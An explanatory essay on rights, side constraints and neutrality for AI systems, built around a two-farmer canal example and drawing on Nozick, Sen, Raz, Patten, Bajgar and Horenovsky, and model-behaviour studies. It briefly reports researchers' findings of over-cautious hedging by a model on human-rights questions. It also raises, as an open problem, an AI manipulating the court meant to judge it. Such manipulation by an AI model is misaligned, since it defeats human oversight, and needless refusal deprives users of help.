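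Under this constraint, as under the Pareto constraint, the AI still needs a rule for choosing among the permitted options. Its choice also depends on how many points A has a right to. If he had a right to only 3, the AI would open the gate fully, and if he had a right to 6, it would mend the leak.

Now suppose A has a right to 6 points and B has a right to 4.

| Option | A's harvest (right to 6) | B's harvest (right to 4) | Whose right the AI fails to respect |
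|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate shut | 6 | 2 | B's |
| Open it fully | 3 | 9 | A's |
| Open it halfway | 5 | 6 | A's |
| Keep it shut and mend a leak | 6 | 3 | B's |

No option respects both rights. A strict side constraint forbids all four, including doing nothing, so it cannot tell the AI what to do.

### A proposal based on human rights

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that rights limit what AI systems may do. A negative right protects its holder from interference, whereas a positive right entitles its holder to something, such as health care. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with negative rights that already have wide support, including the rights to life, security of the person and property, and the right not to be tortured. Countries would agree on the full list in an international convention and could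 later add other rights, such as a right not to be lied to by AI systems, or rights for animals.

Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights for two main reasons. The state is the natural provider of things like pensions, and requiring every AI system to supply them would make little sense. Negative rights are also less controversial. They think that even authoritarian governments would not want AI systems violating people's rights on their own initiative. They give no moral argument for the rights on their list, because countries can agree on the protections without agreeing on the reasons for them. They add on Verfassungsblog that these rights would have to go beyond present human rights law, which has mainly protected citizens from the state.

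A phrase like "the right to property" is too vague for a machine to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore say that an AI's behaviour respects human rights if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. The court would ask which rights are relevant, whether the behaviour interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The AI would learn to predict the ruling from past cases, statutes and people's feedback, and would drop any plan that was too likely to violate a right. At the canal, the AI would estimate how a court would rule if A sued over the gate, so it would not need its own theory of property.

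#### How the proposal handles conflicts

In law, most human rights are principles, which courts weigh against each other case by case when they conflict. If one person's freedom of speech conflicts with another's privacy, nobody can say in advance which will prevail. Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI could learn to imitate this weighing. A few rights are rules instead. When rules conflict, the law has to specify which takes precedence, as when it forbids killing but makes an exception for self-defence. Under international and European human rights law, the right not to be tortured always takes precedence.

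A right may therefore give way to another right, and sometimes to a public interest such as national security, if the law has set out the exception in advance or a legitimate public authority makes the decision. This makes the proposal less strict than Nozick's view. For example, the AI may weigh A's property against B's. But a right should not give way to the AI's own task, so the AI may not take A's property just to help its user. When the AI is unsure whether a plan is permissible, it should choose a safer one or ask a human.

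#### How much risk is acceptable?

An AI that refused to take any risk of violating a right could do nothing, much like one that must never harm anyone. Bajgar and Horenovsky would therefore block plans above a very low level of risk and penalise smaller risks in proportion. If R with the subscript max is the most reward the AI can earn from its task, the penalty for a violation is

$$\frac{R_{max}}{p}.$$

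The paper describes p as the minimum probability with which the AI should respect the right, but the formula doesn't work if p means that. Suppose the maximum reward is 100 and p is 0.99, which gives a penalty of about 101. A plan that earns 100 points and has a 90 percent chance of violating the right is still worth about 100 − 91 = 9 points, so the penalty alone would not deter the AI. The formula works if p is instead the highest acceptable risk of a violation. If p is 0.01, the penalty is 10,000, and a plan that earns 100 points is worth carrying out only if its risk of violating the right is below 1 percent.

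Even tiny risks add up. An AI that makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of violating a right, has about a 63 percent chance of violating at least one. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite American road deaths in 2018, about 1.3 for every 10,000 vehicles, as an example of the risk people tolerate from another technology. They think advanced AI might be able to do far better.

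#### What Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open

An AI that needs a court's approval has a reason to manipulate the court. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider this one of the main open problems with their proposal, though they point out that other approaches to AI safety have similar problems. They suggest letting courts revise their judgements later, with better tools and more knowledge of what the AI did. But that only helps if the AI can't influence the later judges too.

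They also leave military systems to future work and offer only limited protection against effects on society that neither the AI nor a court could predict. They do not try to say how an AI should choose among the actions that rights allow. They warn that technology might end up operating at the limits of human rights everywhere while people miss out on much of its potential benefit.

### Can rights be defined so that they never conflict?

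The farmers' rights to 6 and 4 points conflict because they are rights to harvests that the canal cannot supply. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued, most fully in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), that a proper set of rights must be compossible, meaning that people can carry out all the duties it imposes without one duty preventing another. He thought rights can meet this condition if each gives its holder control over particular things at particular times and no two people's holdings overlap.

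For example, A could own the water that flows by day and B the water that flows by night. The AI can respect both rights, because no water belongs to both farmers. It can also respect both if each farmer owns half of whatever water flows. But if each owns 100 litres a second and the flow drops to 150, the rights conflict again.

Negative rights, which only forbid interference, have a similar advantage because an AI can usually respect everyone's rights at once by doing nothing. But doing nothing can still interfere with someone, such as when a motor is holding the gate shut or the AI is already driving a car. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore treat inaction as a fallback only where it is safe.

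#### Effects that cross boundaries

People's holdings are harder to keep apart than these examples suggest. Suppose B washes out a pigsty with his water at night, and this leaves A's water dirty in the morning. If A has a right to clean water, B cannot use his own water as he likes. If A has no such right, he owns something less valuable than he thought. Either answer leaves one of them worse off, as with Coase's doctor and confectioner.

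Steiner could reply that this only shows the need to define the rights more precisely. Once the law says who may dirty the water, the two rights no longer conflict. This is a good reply, but someone still has to decide between A and B before the AI can look up the answer. The AI may also face cases that nobody thought of when they defined the rights.

Rights that never conflict can also be very unfair. If A owned all the water, day and night, no rights would conflict, and an AI that kept the gate shut would respect every right even if B starved. Steiner thought everyone is entitled to an equal share of natural resources, which would rule this out. But that view needs its own defence, since the requirement that rights never conflict would also allow A to own everything.

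### What to do when rights conflict

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a person can still have a right even when it is permissible to act against it. In one of her examples, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on your porch while you are away. It is permissible for someone to break open the box and take the drug to save the child. In Thomson's terms, they infringe your right but do not violate it, because they do nothing wrong. You still had a right to the drug, which explains why they owe you compensation.

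In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she argued that the more stringent a right is, the more good it must do to justify infringing it. We can express a simple version of this as a threshold. The AI may infringe someone's right only if

$$G \geq \tau L,$$

where G is what others gain, L is what the holder of the right loses, and τ (tau) is the threshold. An infinite threshold would make the right absolute.

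Suppose again that A has a right to 5 points. Opening the gate fully instead of halfway gives B three more points and takes two from A, so B's gain is 1.5 times A's loss. The AI may open the gate fully only if τ is 1.5 or less. This rule is much the same as giving extra weight to A's points below 5, and a designer might program it that way.

#### The trouble with thresholds

Thresholds let us take rights seriously without letting a thousand people die to protect one person's box. Nozick left open whether side constraints should give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". But no argument seems to favour any exact number. If the threshold τ is 1,000, the AI may not take one point from A to save others 999 points, but it may do so to save them 1,000. A defender can reply that many sensible rules have vague limits, and that people can recognise a clear catastrophe even if they disagree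 about where catastrophes begin. A designer could also have the AI consult people in cases near the threshold, though it wouldn't always have time.

The designer would also have to decide whether tiny gains to a million people add up towards G, the same dispute as in the electricity case.

Compensation can resolve some conflicts without a high threshold. In the case where A has a right to 6 and B to 4, the AI could open the gate halfway and have B give A one point of his harvest. A would then have 6 and B 5, so each would have at least what he is entitled to. This works only if A's right is to a harvest of a certain value. If he has a right to the water itself, the AI has taken it without his consent, and paying him afterwards does not restore his choice of whether to sell.

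#### Waldron on conflicting duties

Jeremy Waldron thought that conflicts between rights are more or less inevitable. In *Rights in Conflict* (1989), he started from the view that a person has a right when an interest of theirs is important enough to place duties on others. Many people have such interests, and it is not always possible to satisfy them all.

He also pointed out that one right can give rise to many duties. A right not to be tortured, for example, requires officials to investigate complaints and train the police, as well as not to torture anyone. Conflicts are usually between particular duties, so the other duties that come with each right still apply. If the AI can't give both farmers enough water this year, it may still have duties to warn them early, share the shortage fairly and store more water for next year. It would overlook these duties if it asked only whose right takes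 priority.

Waldron's approach fits how courts usually treat human rights, but it lacks some of the firmness that made side constraints appealing. If the AI may weigh duties against each other, people have to trust its judgment. A and B could at least appeal to a court when they think the AI got it wrong, if the AI defers to one as Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest.

### Two readers and one book

Even rights over purely personal matters can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the first is better. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves this for "an extremely weak form" of individual liberty, which requires only that at least two people each have the final say between at least one pair of options. Sen's examples of personal matters include the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

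Sen's story has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude, Lewd or nobody will read. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to have to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
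| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now suppose an AI has to decide who gets the book.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he prefers nobody. So "nobody" is better than "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it. So "Lewd" is better than "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" is better than "Lewd".

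The three judgements form a cycle, as Econlib's account of the case points out. Whichever option the AI chooses, another is better, so it cannot respect both people's rights and the Pareto principle.

The same problem can arise with four options. Suppose the first person has the final say between x and y, and the second between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Then x beats y because the first person says so, y beats z because both prefer it, z beats w because the second person says so, and w beats x because both prefer it. To avoid the circle, we have to give up one of the rights or the Pareto principle, or limit the preferences the rule has to handle.

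#### Letting people make a deal

One common reply to Sen's argument is that people can choose not to use their rights. Prude can agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, thinks this makes the argument a bad one, since even an odd bargain is consistent with liberalism if the two make it freely.

A commenter on Holbo's post objected that somebody might have to enforce the bargain. If Lewd later picked up the book, the state would have to punish him for reading it, which doesn't seem very liberal. Another commenter answered that an agreement between friends need not be a legal contract. Holbo accepted that a liberal state will enforce some foolish contracts but thought it could refuse to enforce the worst, such as those in which people sell themselves into slavery.

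The AI may be able to avoid a contract by offering the book to one person at a time, starting with Prude. He knows that Lewd will read the book if he refuses, so he reads it himself. If the AI asked Lewd first, Lewd would read it, because he knows that Prude would refuse. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so asking Prude first gives them the result they prefer without overruling either of them. This works only if there is just one copy and the AI knows what each of them wants.

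#### Treating rights as limits

Nozick replied instead that rights should not rank outcomes. Each person settles the matters they have a right to settle, and any social ranking applies only to what is left. Prude decides not to read the book, Lewd decides to read it, and the AI has nothing to rank. This removes the contradiction, but Lewd ends up with the book even though both would rather Prude had it.

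For an AI, this may be the right result. If Lewd reading the book is the baseline, having Prude read it instead is a Pareto improvement, but the AI should not make Prude read it against his will just because he thinks Lewd reading it is worse. It can suggest the exchange and let them accept or refuse.

#### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

The paradox arises only because Prude and Lewd care about what the other reads. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for making collective decisions than on people respecting each other's personal choices. The AI could ignore what each wants the other to read. Lewd would then get the book, and neither would have a complaint that the AI recognises.

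This is like leaving out Gregg's and Jeff's wish to punish heretics, and it is just as hard to decide which wishes to ignore, since A's wish that B not wash out his pigsty is also about how B behaves. Ignoring some wishes may not help with other kinds of freedom either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* applies Sen's reasoning to republican freedom, which is freedom from the kind of domination B was under when A held the only key to the gate. The paper finds a similar conflict with the Pareto principle and argues that some of the usual ways of escaping it by restricting preferences are not easily available. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can still occur when people are allowed to describe the same events differently, which some had hoped would soften the paradox.

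### Ruin without a violation

Suppose B hires an AI to run his farm. The AI forecasts the weather better than anyone else, buys seed when it is cheap and sells wheat at a price that another farmer, A, cannot match. After two bad years, A sells his land to B at the market price. Then the same thing happens to 39 other farmers. The AI has not lied, threatened anyone or taken anything that did not belong to B, so it has respected everyone's negative rights.

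Each farmer is one of Mill's disappointed competitors. But Mill allowed their losses because people in general benefit from competition, and that may no longer be true. Suppose each of the 40 farmers loses 5 points, 200 in total, and B gains 50. If bread gets cheaper and each of the village's other 1,000 people gains 0.3 points, the total gain is 350, which is more than the farmers lose, and Mill's argument still works. If the AI then raises prices because B has no rivals left, and each villager's gain falls to 0.1, the total gain is 150, which is less than the farmers lose. The farmers' rights are the same in both cases, so a constraint based only on those rights would either allow both or forbid both.

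Competition between people usually has limits that we take for granted. A successful farmer gets tired, makes mistakes and can manage only so much land, and someone who fails at farming may do well at something else. A very capable AI might win in many trades at once and leave the losers with no other trade to move into. The AI may have won by being better at the work, which is normally a fair way to win, so it is hard to call the contest unfair.

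#### Possible protections

Bajgar and Horenovsky expect other rules, alongside human rights, to protect things like competition and financial stability, as the law already does. Laws against monopoly might stop B from buying every farm or raising prices afterwards. They would help A less if he lost his farm because bread really did become cheaper, since such laws usually aim to keep markets competitive rather than keep every competitor in business.

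Another possibility is to limit what anyone may own. Nozick defended strong property rights, but he accepted a limit, taken from John Locke, that people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off. In his example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. A similar limit might stop B's AI from buying up all the village's water. However, Nozick judged whether people were worse off by comparing their situation with how they would have fared if nobody had been able to own such things, which may be a very low baseline. If A is poor but better off than he would be in a world without farms, the limit doesn't protect him.

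The village could also give everyone a positive right to a minimum income and tax B to pay for it. The AI could then compete without the losers going hungry. This fits Bajgar and Horenovsky's view that positive rights are mainly the state's responsibility. It would not satisfy Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he thought a legitimate state only protects rights of life, liberty, property and contract. An income also would not give A back the work he had built his life around. And if the AI's success made B more powerful than the village council, the council might be unable to collect the tax.

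A designer could instead let rights exclude some options and have the AI count everyone's setbacks when choosing among the rest. The AI would never steal A's water, and it would also treat his ruin as a reason not to undercut him. But an AI that gave full weight to every competitor's loss would be a poor assistant. It might advise a student to do badly in an exam so that someone else could have the place.

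Mill's argument suggests a compromise in which the AI ignores ordinary competitive losses, which people accept because they benefit from the same rules, and counts a loss only when it threatens someone's livelihood or could let the winner shut everybody else out. The designer would have to decide where to draw that line. The AI would also have to consider the combined effect of its decisions, because a series of land sales that each look harmless could leave B owning the whole valley.

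## Can an AI stay neutral between people whose goals conflict?

When a designer decides which competitive losses an AI should count, some of the people affected will disagree. It may seem safer to build an AI that takes no side between A and B. But people use the word "neutral" in at least three ways:

- The AI doesn't intervene.
- The AI affects both sides equally.
- The AI applies the same procedure to both sides.

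At the canal, these lead to three different actions. Suppose again that the gate stood half open until its chain broke last night. An AI that doesn't intervene leaves the gate shut, so A gets 6 points and B gets 2. An AI that must affect both farmers equally, compared with the 5 and 6 points they could expect yesterday, opens the gate halfway. Every other option raises one farmer's payoff and lowers the other's. An AI that applies the same procedure to both could toss a coin and let the winner choose, then mend the leak if A wins or open the gate fully if B wins. A shut gate is just as good for A as mending the leak, but we assume he is willing to help.

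### Raz's definition

The political philosopher Joseph Raz analysed the idea of equal effect in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing about the state, which some liberals think should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes Raz's definition and defends his conclusions. In Raz's main sense, someone is neutral only if three conditions hold:

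1. They can affect the fortunes of the parties.
2. They help or hinder the parties to an equal degree.
3. They act for reasons that essentially depend on this equality.

Raz called this principled neutrality. He used the term by-product neutrality for cases where only the first two conditions hold, because the equal effect may be an accident. Suppose an AI mends the two leaks that lose the most water. One happens to be on A's side and the other on B's, so each farmer gains a point. If next year's two worst leaks are both on A's side, this AI will mend both, while an AI with principled neutrality will look for repairs that help the farmers equally.

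Raz also distinguished between comprehensive and narrow neutrality. Comprehensive neutrality requires helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to the conflict. Narrow neutrality requires this only for activities and resources that the parties wouldn't want without the conflict. Selling weapons to one side in a war breaks narrow neutrality, while continuing to sell food to one side breaks only comprehensive neutrality, because people need food in peacetime too.

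Suppose A and B take their dispute over the water to court. If the AI drafts A's legal arguments and not B's, it isn't even narrowly neutral. If it just keeps doing A's accounts, it is narrowly neutral but not comprehensively neutral, because A can spend the money he saves on a better lawyer. An AI with thousands of users could follow the narrow rule fairly easily by staying out of their disputes. To follow the comprehensive rule, it would have to track how all its other help affected every dispute.

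Raz thought narrow neutrality was not enough for the state, because a conflict over how to live involves the whole of life. Wojciech Sadurski argued that many such conflicts, like the one over whether the law should ban obscene books, concern particular resources. If an atheist government stops a man from becoming a priest, better sports facilities will not satisfy him, but Sadurski thought the state could still be neutral about the resources that becoming a priest requires. Iwasa replies that letting him become a priest is not neutral towards people who want an atheist society. That is true, but it does not show that the conflict involves the whole of life, as Raz claimed.

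#### Which goals people come to have

For an AI that talks to people, it also matters whether neutrality concerns only people's chances of achieving the goals they already have, or also their chances of adopting one goal rather than another. Raz, who raised this question, assumed that defenders of neutrality wanted both kinds, while Sadurski thought neutrality about which goals people adopt was impossible and unnecessary.

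Suppose an AI gives farmers and fishermen equal help but makes farming sound more exciting to every child who asks about jobs. It is neutral in the help it gives, but not in its influence on which goals people adopt. Attainable utility cannot capture this difference, because it measures how well people can achieve their goals, regardless of where those goals came from.

### The father and his children

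Alan Montefiore described two children who each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older child is stronger and more resourceful, so she will win whether he stays out of it or helps or hinders both equally. Montefiore remarked that this may look like an odd form of neutrality to the weaker child. Raz concluded that neutrality differs from fairness and is sometimes unfair.

Montefiore assumed that the older child would win. If the result is less certain, equal help can favor one child. Suppose the older child has a strength of 6 and the younger has 4, and each child's chance of winning is proportional to her strength. Without their father's involvement, the older child wins 60 percent of the time. If he adds 3 to each child's strength, they have 9 and 7, and the older child's chance falls to about 56 percent. If he instead takes 3 from each, they have 3 and 1, and her chance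 rises to 75 percent.

Raz's definition is about the parties' fortunes, so in this case the father is neutral only if he leaves the 60 percent unchanged. Likewise, in any pure conflict, an AI that affects both sides equally must preserve the baseline balance, even if one side starts with an advantage. Outside pure conflict, the AI could also help both sides equally, for example by mending one leak on each farmer's side so that each gains a point. But it would then have to know that a point means as much to A as to B. An AI that tosses a coin or does nothing can avoid that comparison.

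### Uruguay and the war between Somalia and Ethiopia

Raz argued that both helping and not helping can be neutral. In his example, Uruguay has no commercial or other links with Somalia or Ethiopia, which are at war. It could supply both with a commodity that only one of them lacks. If not helping counts as hindering, Uruguay hinders the country with the shortage more than the other, so it isn't neutral unless it starts supplying that country. But most people would say Uruguay breaks its neutrality if it starts sending militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting begins.

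Sadurski replied that Uruguay doesn't hinder anyone by staying out. Each side went to war with reasonable expectations about its resources, including what it would get from allies and foreign suppliers. Neither had any reason to expect help from Uruguay, so neither loses anything it was counting on.

Iwasa objects that people in the same situation can have different rational expectations, depending on what they assume. This shows that Sadurski's test won't settle every case, but it doesn't refute his verdict on Uruguay, where both sides would probably expect nothing. The test has a more serious problem when applied to an AI, because the AI helps create the expectations that the test relies on. If the AI has always opened the gate for B, both farmers expect it to continue, so favouring B counts as neutral under the test. A designer could likewise make any policy count as neutral by announcing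 it early enough.

#### Rival baselines

Raz's second, more general argument was that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline. He claimed that there are always rival baselines that lead to conflicting conclusions, with no rational grounds for preferring one. At the canal, the baseline determines which action affects both farmers equally, just as it determines who suffers a setback.

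Raz probably went too far in saying there are no rational grounds for choosing a baseline. If A chained the gate illegally last month, that is a good reason not to use the chained gate as the baseline. But this reason comes from a view about A's and B's rights, not from neutrality. If the farmers disagree about the baseline, they can't settle it by agreeing that the AI should be neutral.

### Three people who want different amounts

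Iwasa adds his own argument that the state may be unable to stay neutral between more than two people. Suppose the state supplies one measurable good, and too much of it is as bad as too little. If one person wants −4 units and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1 unit, which is five away from what each of them wants. If a third person wants 1 unit, supplying that amount favours her, and no amount is equally far from what all three want.

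Only two numbers, x − d and x + d, are at a distance d from any amount x, so when three people want three different amounts, no amount is equally far from all three amounts. Iwasa concludes that in a real society, where many people want many different things, a neutral amount will almost never exist.

He suggests that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying far more than anyone wants, such as 1,000 units. The three people would then be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want. These distances are close in proportion, but the largest exceeds the smallest by 10. If the state supplies 1 unit, the distances are 5, 5 and 0, so the largest exceeds the smallest by only 5. Supplying 1,000 units is therefore more neutral if we compare ratios but less neutral if we compare differences.

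The example shows that a neutral state can't always leave everyone equally satisfied. But Raz's definition doesn't require equal satisfaction, because it concerns how much an action helps or hinders people. If the state already supplies 0 units and continues to, it neither helps nor hinders anyone relative to that baseline, even though the three people remain 4, 6 and 1 units from what they want.

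The example also doesn't refute neutral procedures. The state could ask everyone how much they want and supply the middle amount. The third person gets the 1 unit she wants, but only because her request falls between the other two. If she had wanted 10, the state would have supplied 6. This procedure is also harder to manipulate than taking the average. If the person who wants −4 claims to want −19, the average falls from 1 to −4, which is what he wanted, but the middle amount is still 1.

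### Equal treatment instead of equal effects

Iwasa also takes an objection from Michael Perry, that any argument for neutral politics depends on values some people reject, so neutrality has no neutral justification. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten accepts that the argument depends on such values but thinks this does neutrality no harm. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway just to preserve its friendship with Sweden. It would still be neutral, even though its reason had nothing to do with neutrality. Similarly, a designer can have an AI treat two people alike because she thinks this is fair, without claiming that everyone agrees.

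Patten argues that philosophers have been wrong to look for a state's neutrality in the intentions behind its policies or in their effects. If neutrality depended on intentions, a parliament could give one church special privileges and still be neutral, as long as it wanted only to strengthen the state's authority and made no judgement about which religion was true. If neutrality depended on effects, almost no policy would be neutral. Even basic freedoms make it harder for dull ways of life to survive, because people can leave them.

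He therefore looks at the policy itself. His view, which he calls neutrality of treatment, is that the state must be equally accommodating towards rival ways of life. If it taxes the goods that one group uses at 15 percent and the goods that another uses at 25 percent, it isn't neutral, whatever its reasons and even if nobody buys less. But if a council opens a field to all team sports, it treats softball and cricket alike, even if the town has too few cricketers to play a game.

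A state can treat people equally in several ways:

- It can apply general rules and otherwise leave people alone, as when it protects free speech or separates church and state.
- It can provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service.
- It can give different groups comparable help, such as a skateboard park for some and squash courts for others.

#### Equal hours or equal harvests

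Equal treatment can produce unequal results. Suppose the AI has 90 hours of pumping to divide between two farmers. A gains one point for every 10 hours, and B, whose soil is sandy, gains one point for every 20. If each gets 45 hours, A gains 4.5 points and B gains 2.25. For both to gain 3 points, the AI must give A 30 hours and B 60.

Under neutrality of treatment, the AI would divide the hours equally. Such an AI is much easier to build because it doesn't have to predict harvests or compare points between people. But someone still has to decide what to divide equally. If B's pipes carry half as much water per hour as A's, equal hours give him half as much water, and the farmers will disagree about whether to divide hours or litres equally.

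#### The weaker child again

Patten defends equal treatment because it gives people a fair opportunity to pursue the aims they actually have. If a council uses everybody's taxes to build an expensive lacrosse ground and gives other activities nothing comparable, it takes money that other residents need for their own aims. He considers equal treatment a weighty reason but not an absolute rule. If a small subsidy is the only way to save opera from disappearing, the council may be right to pay it, even though this is slightly unfair to people who don't care for opera.

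Patten also considers the objection that doing nothing while a bully beats up a weaker person is a strange way of not taking sides. On this objection, fairness may require the state to make people's aims equally successful. Patten replies that the council would then have to make cricket as successful as softball, or hold softball back, which seems wrong. He thinks people who already have a fair share of resources can't complain if the aims they adopt are unpopular or difficult. He admits that this depends on the controversial view that justice requires the state to give people fair shares of resources, not equal success.

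The reply works better for cricket than for the quarrelling children, because the cricketers adopted their sport, while the younger child didn't choose to be weak. But Patten doesn't have to be neutral towards a bully, because he excludes aims hostile to other people's freedom to pursue their own. For the same reason, he would presumably exclude Gregg's and Jeff's wish to punish heretics. An AI that treats people equally would therefore need to know which aims to exclude and whether people started with fair shares.

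### Lotteries and queues

Lotteries seem neutral because the draw takes no account of what anyone wants. The loser still suffers a setback, but nobody has decided that his goal matters less. At the canal, though, a coin toss isn't very good. If the AI mends the leak when A wins and opens the gate fully when B wins, A can expect 4.5 points and B 6. Opening the gate halfway gives them 5 and 6, so the AI could have made A better off without making B worse off. A lottery makes more sense when the AI can't find a compromise, such as when two patients need the same organ.

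The designer also has to decide what the AI picks at random, and this choice favors one farmer over the other. If the AI picks at random from its four options, each farmer can expect 5 points. A prefers this, because two of the four options give him his best result. B prefers a coin toss to decide which farmer chooses.

Queues are also impartial in the sense that the AI doesn't need to know anybody's goal. First come, first served can be reasonable if people who arrive earlier have waited longer, but it is less reasonable if it mostly rewards speed. Suppose a clinic releases 100 appointments at midnight and 200 people want one. Sixty have AI assistants that book within a second. The other 140 compete for the remaining 40 places, so each has about a 29 percent chance. A lottery would have given everyone a 50 percent chance, as long as the assistants couldn't enter more than once.

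### Political neutrality in language models

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply these philosophical arguments to AI systems. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI can fully achieve it. A moderate answer is still a political position, and refusing to answer implicitly favours the stronger side, a point for which they cite Iwasa. Nobody can be certain of an answer's effects or the intentions behind it. There are also technical obstacles, because developers train models on text and ratings from people with biases, and a model that is balanced on average may still sometimes give a one-sided answer.

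Fisher and colleagues think developers should aim for approximations instead. They propose eight, and acknowledge that each has costs.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | It may confuse people or hint at a view |
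| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | The answer may still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks | It can't adapt to the person |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
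| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different biases | Some of the models may spread misinformation |

Some of these techniques are incompatible. If a conservative and a liberal ask the same model whom to vote for, uniform neutrality requires similar answers, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. Reflective neutrality can also have very unequal effects. If 70 percent of users support one party, a model that helps each user argue for their own party gives the majority party far more help in total.

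The paper takes the idea of approximation from Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. But Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that the state can't even approximate neutrality between ideas of a good life. If Raz was right about rival baselines, a change that makes an AI more neutral by one standard may make it less neutral by another, so developers have to say which kind of neutrality they are trying to approximate. The phrase "approximate neutrality" doesn't specify the kind, but the eight techniques do.

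Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, which newer ones have since replaced. On questions about political opinions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing its bias in 8.1 percent of answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 21 percent. They had GPT-4o classify all the answers, including its own. People who checked a small sample agreed with its classifications only 75 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

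The researchers had also decided which kind of answer was right for each type of question. They wanted models to support universal human rights directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers about those rights, which they treated as excessive caution. Someone who thinks a neutral model should present both sides of every dispute would disagree, and the test can't show who is right.

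### What developers say an assistant owes to other people

Most AI systems today work for particular people, so their developers don't expect them to be neutral between a user and everyone else. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude acts on behalf of its principals and should give weight to their instructions, but it should still take other people's interests into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude and the users of those products.

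In one of its examples, negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Suppose B uses Claude to buy water from A and would pay up to 7 points for it. On a natural reading, Claude may offer 3.5 without revealing B's limit, but it must not claim that 3.5 is all B can afford. If A has his own AI agent, Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, but doesn't have to follow its instructions.

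When a business's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should generally follow the business unless that means actively harming the user or significantly harming third parties. On contested political topics such as abortion, Anthropic wants Claude by default to discuss the arguments without sharing its own opinions. But it also says an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so Claude isn't supposed to avoid conflict by doing nothing.

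OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one of OpenAI's goals is to prevent its models from causing serious harm to "users or others", but it does not directly instruct the models to pursue this goal. They should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's hard rules come before the instructions of developers and users. The hard rules mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command.

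Within those limits, OpenAI doesn't want models to decide whom to obey based on a view of what is good for society. For example, a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without making the user justify the business. When a model acts in the world, it should weigh the task against its side effects, prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises. These precautions may also protect bystanders. Models should be objective by default, but a user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer.

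Both companies therefore let an assistant take its user's side. They protect other people mainly by limiting the methods it may use and the harm it may cause. Under either company's rules, a competitor who loses a sale to a better offer has no grounds for complaint. These rules resemble Mill's view of competition but add a limit on serious harm. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as they intend.

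### Can an AI serve one side without obstructing the other?

An AI that works only for B isn't neutral, and it can obstruct A even when A gains from a deal with B. Suppose B wants the gate fully open and is willing to give A points in exchange. Without an assistant, B would give A 5 points, which leaves A with 8 and B with 4. With an assistant, B gives only 3.5, which leaves A with 6.5 and B with 5.5. A still does better than the 6 points he would get without a deal. But Turner's condition, applied to A, compares his results with the assistant on and off. A gets 1.5 points less with it on, so the assistant obstructs him.

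An assistant can serve one side and still satisfy the condition for both if it finds a deal that leaves each of them better off. Suppose it notices that watering at night wastes less water, so that A's harvest is 4 points instead of 3 when the gate is fully open. If B pays A 4.5, A ends up with 8.5 and B with 4.5, so each gains half a point compared with B bargaining alone. This works only if there is something extra to share.

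An AI can't stay neutral in a pure conflict, because anything Ben's assistant does to improve his chance of stopping the footbridge sets Ana back. Turner's original condition allows this if the set S contains only goals that Ben might have. The assistant can then be non-obstructive for Ben while obstructing Ana, so anyone who calls an assistant non-obstructive should say for whom.

The answer also changes if Ana gets an assistant. Suppose each of them has a 50 percent chance of winning if neither uses an assistant, and a 70 percent chance if only they use one. If both use equally good assistants, each has a 50 percent chance again, so together the assistants obstruct nobody compared with a town that has none. But if Ben switched his off while Ana kept hers, her chance would rise from 50 to 70 percent. The same is true for Ben if Ana switched hers off, so by Turner's test each assistant obstructs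 the other person.

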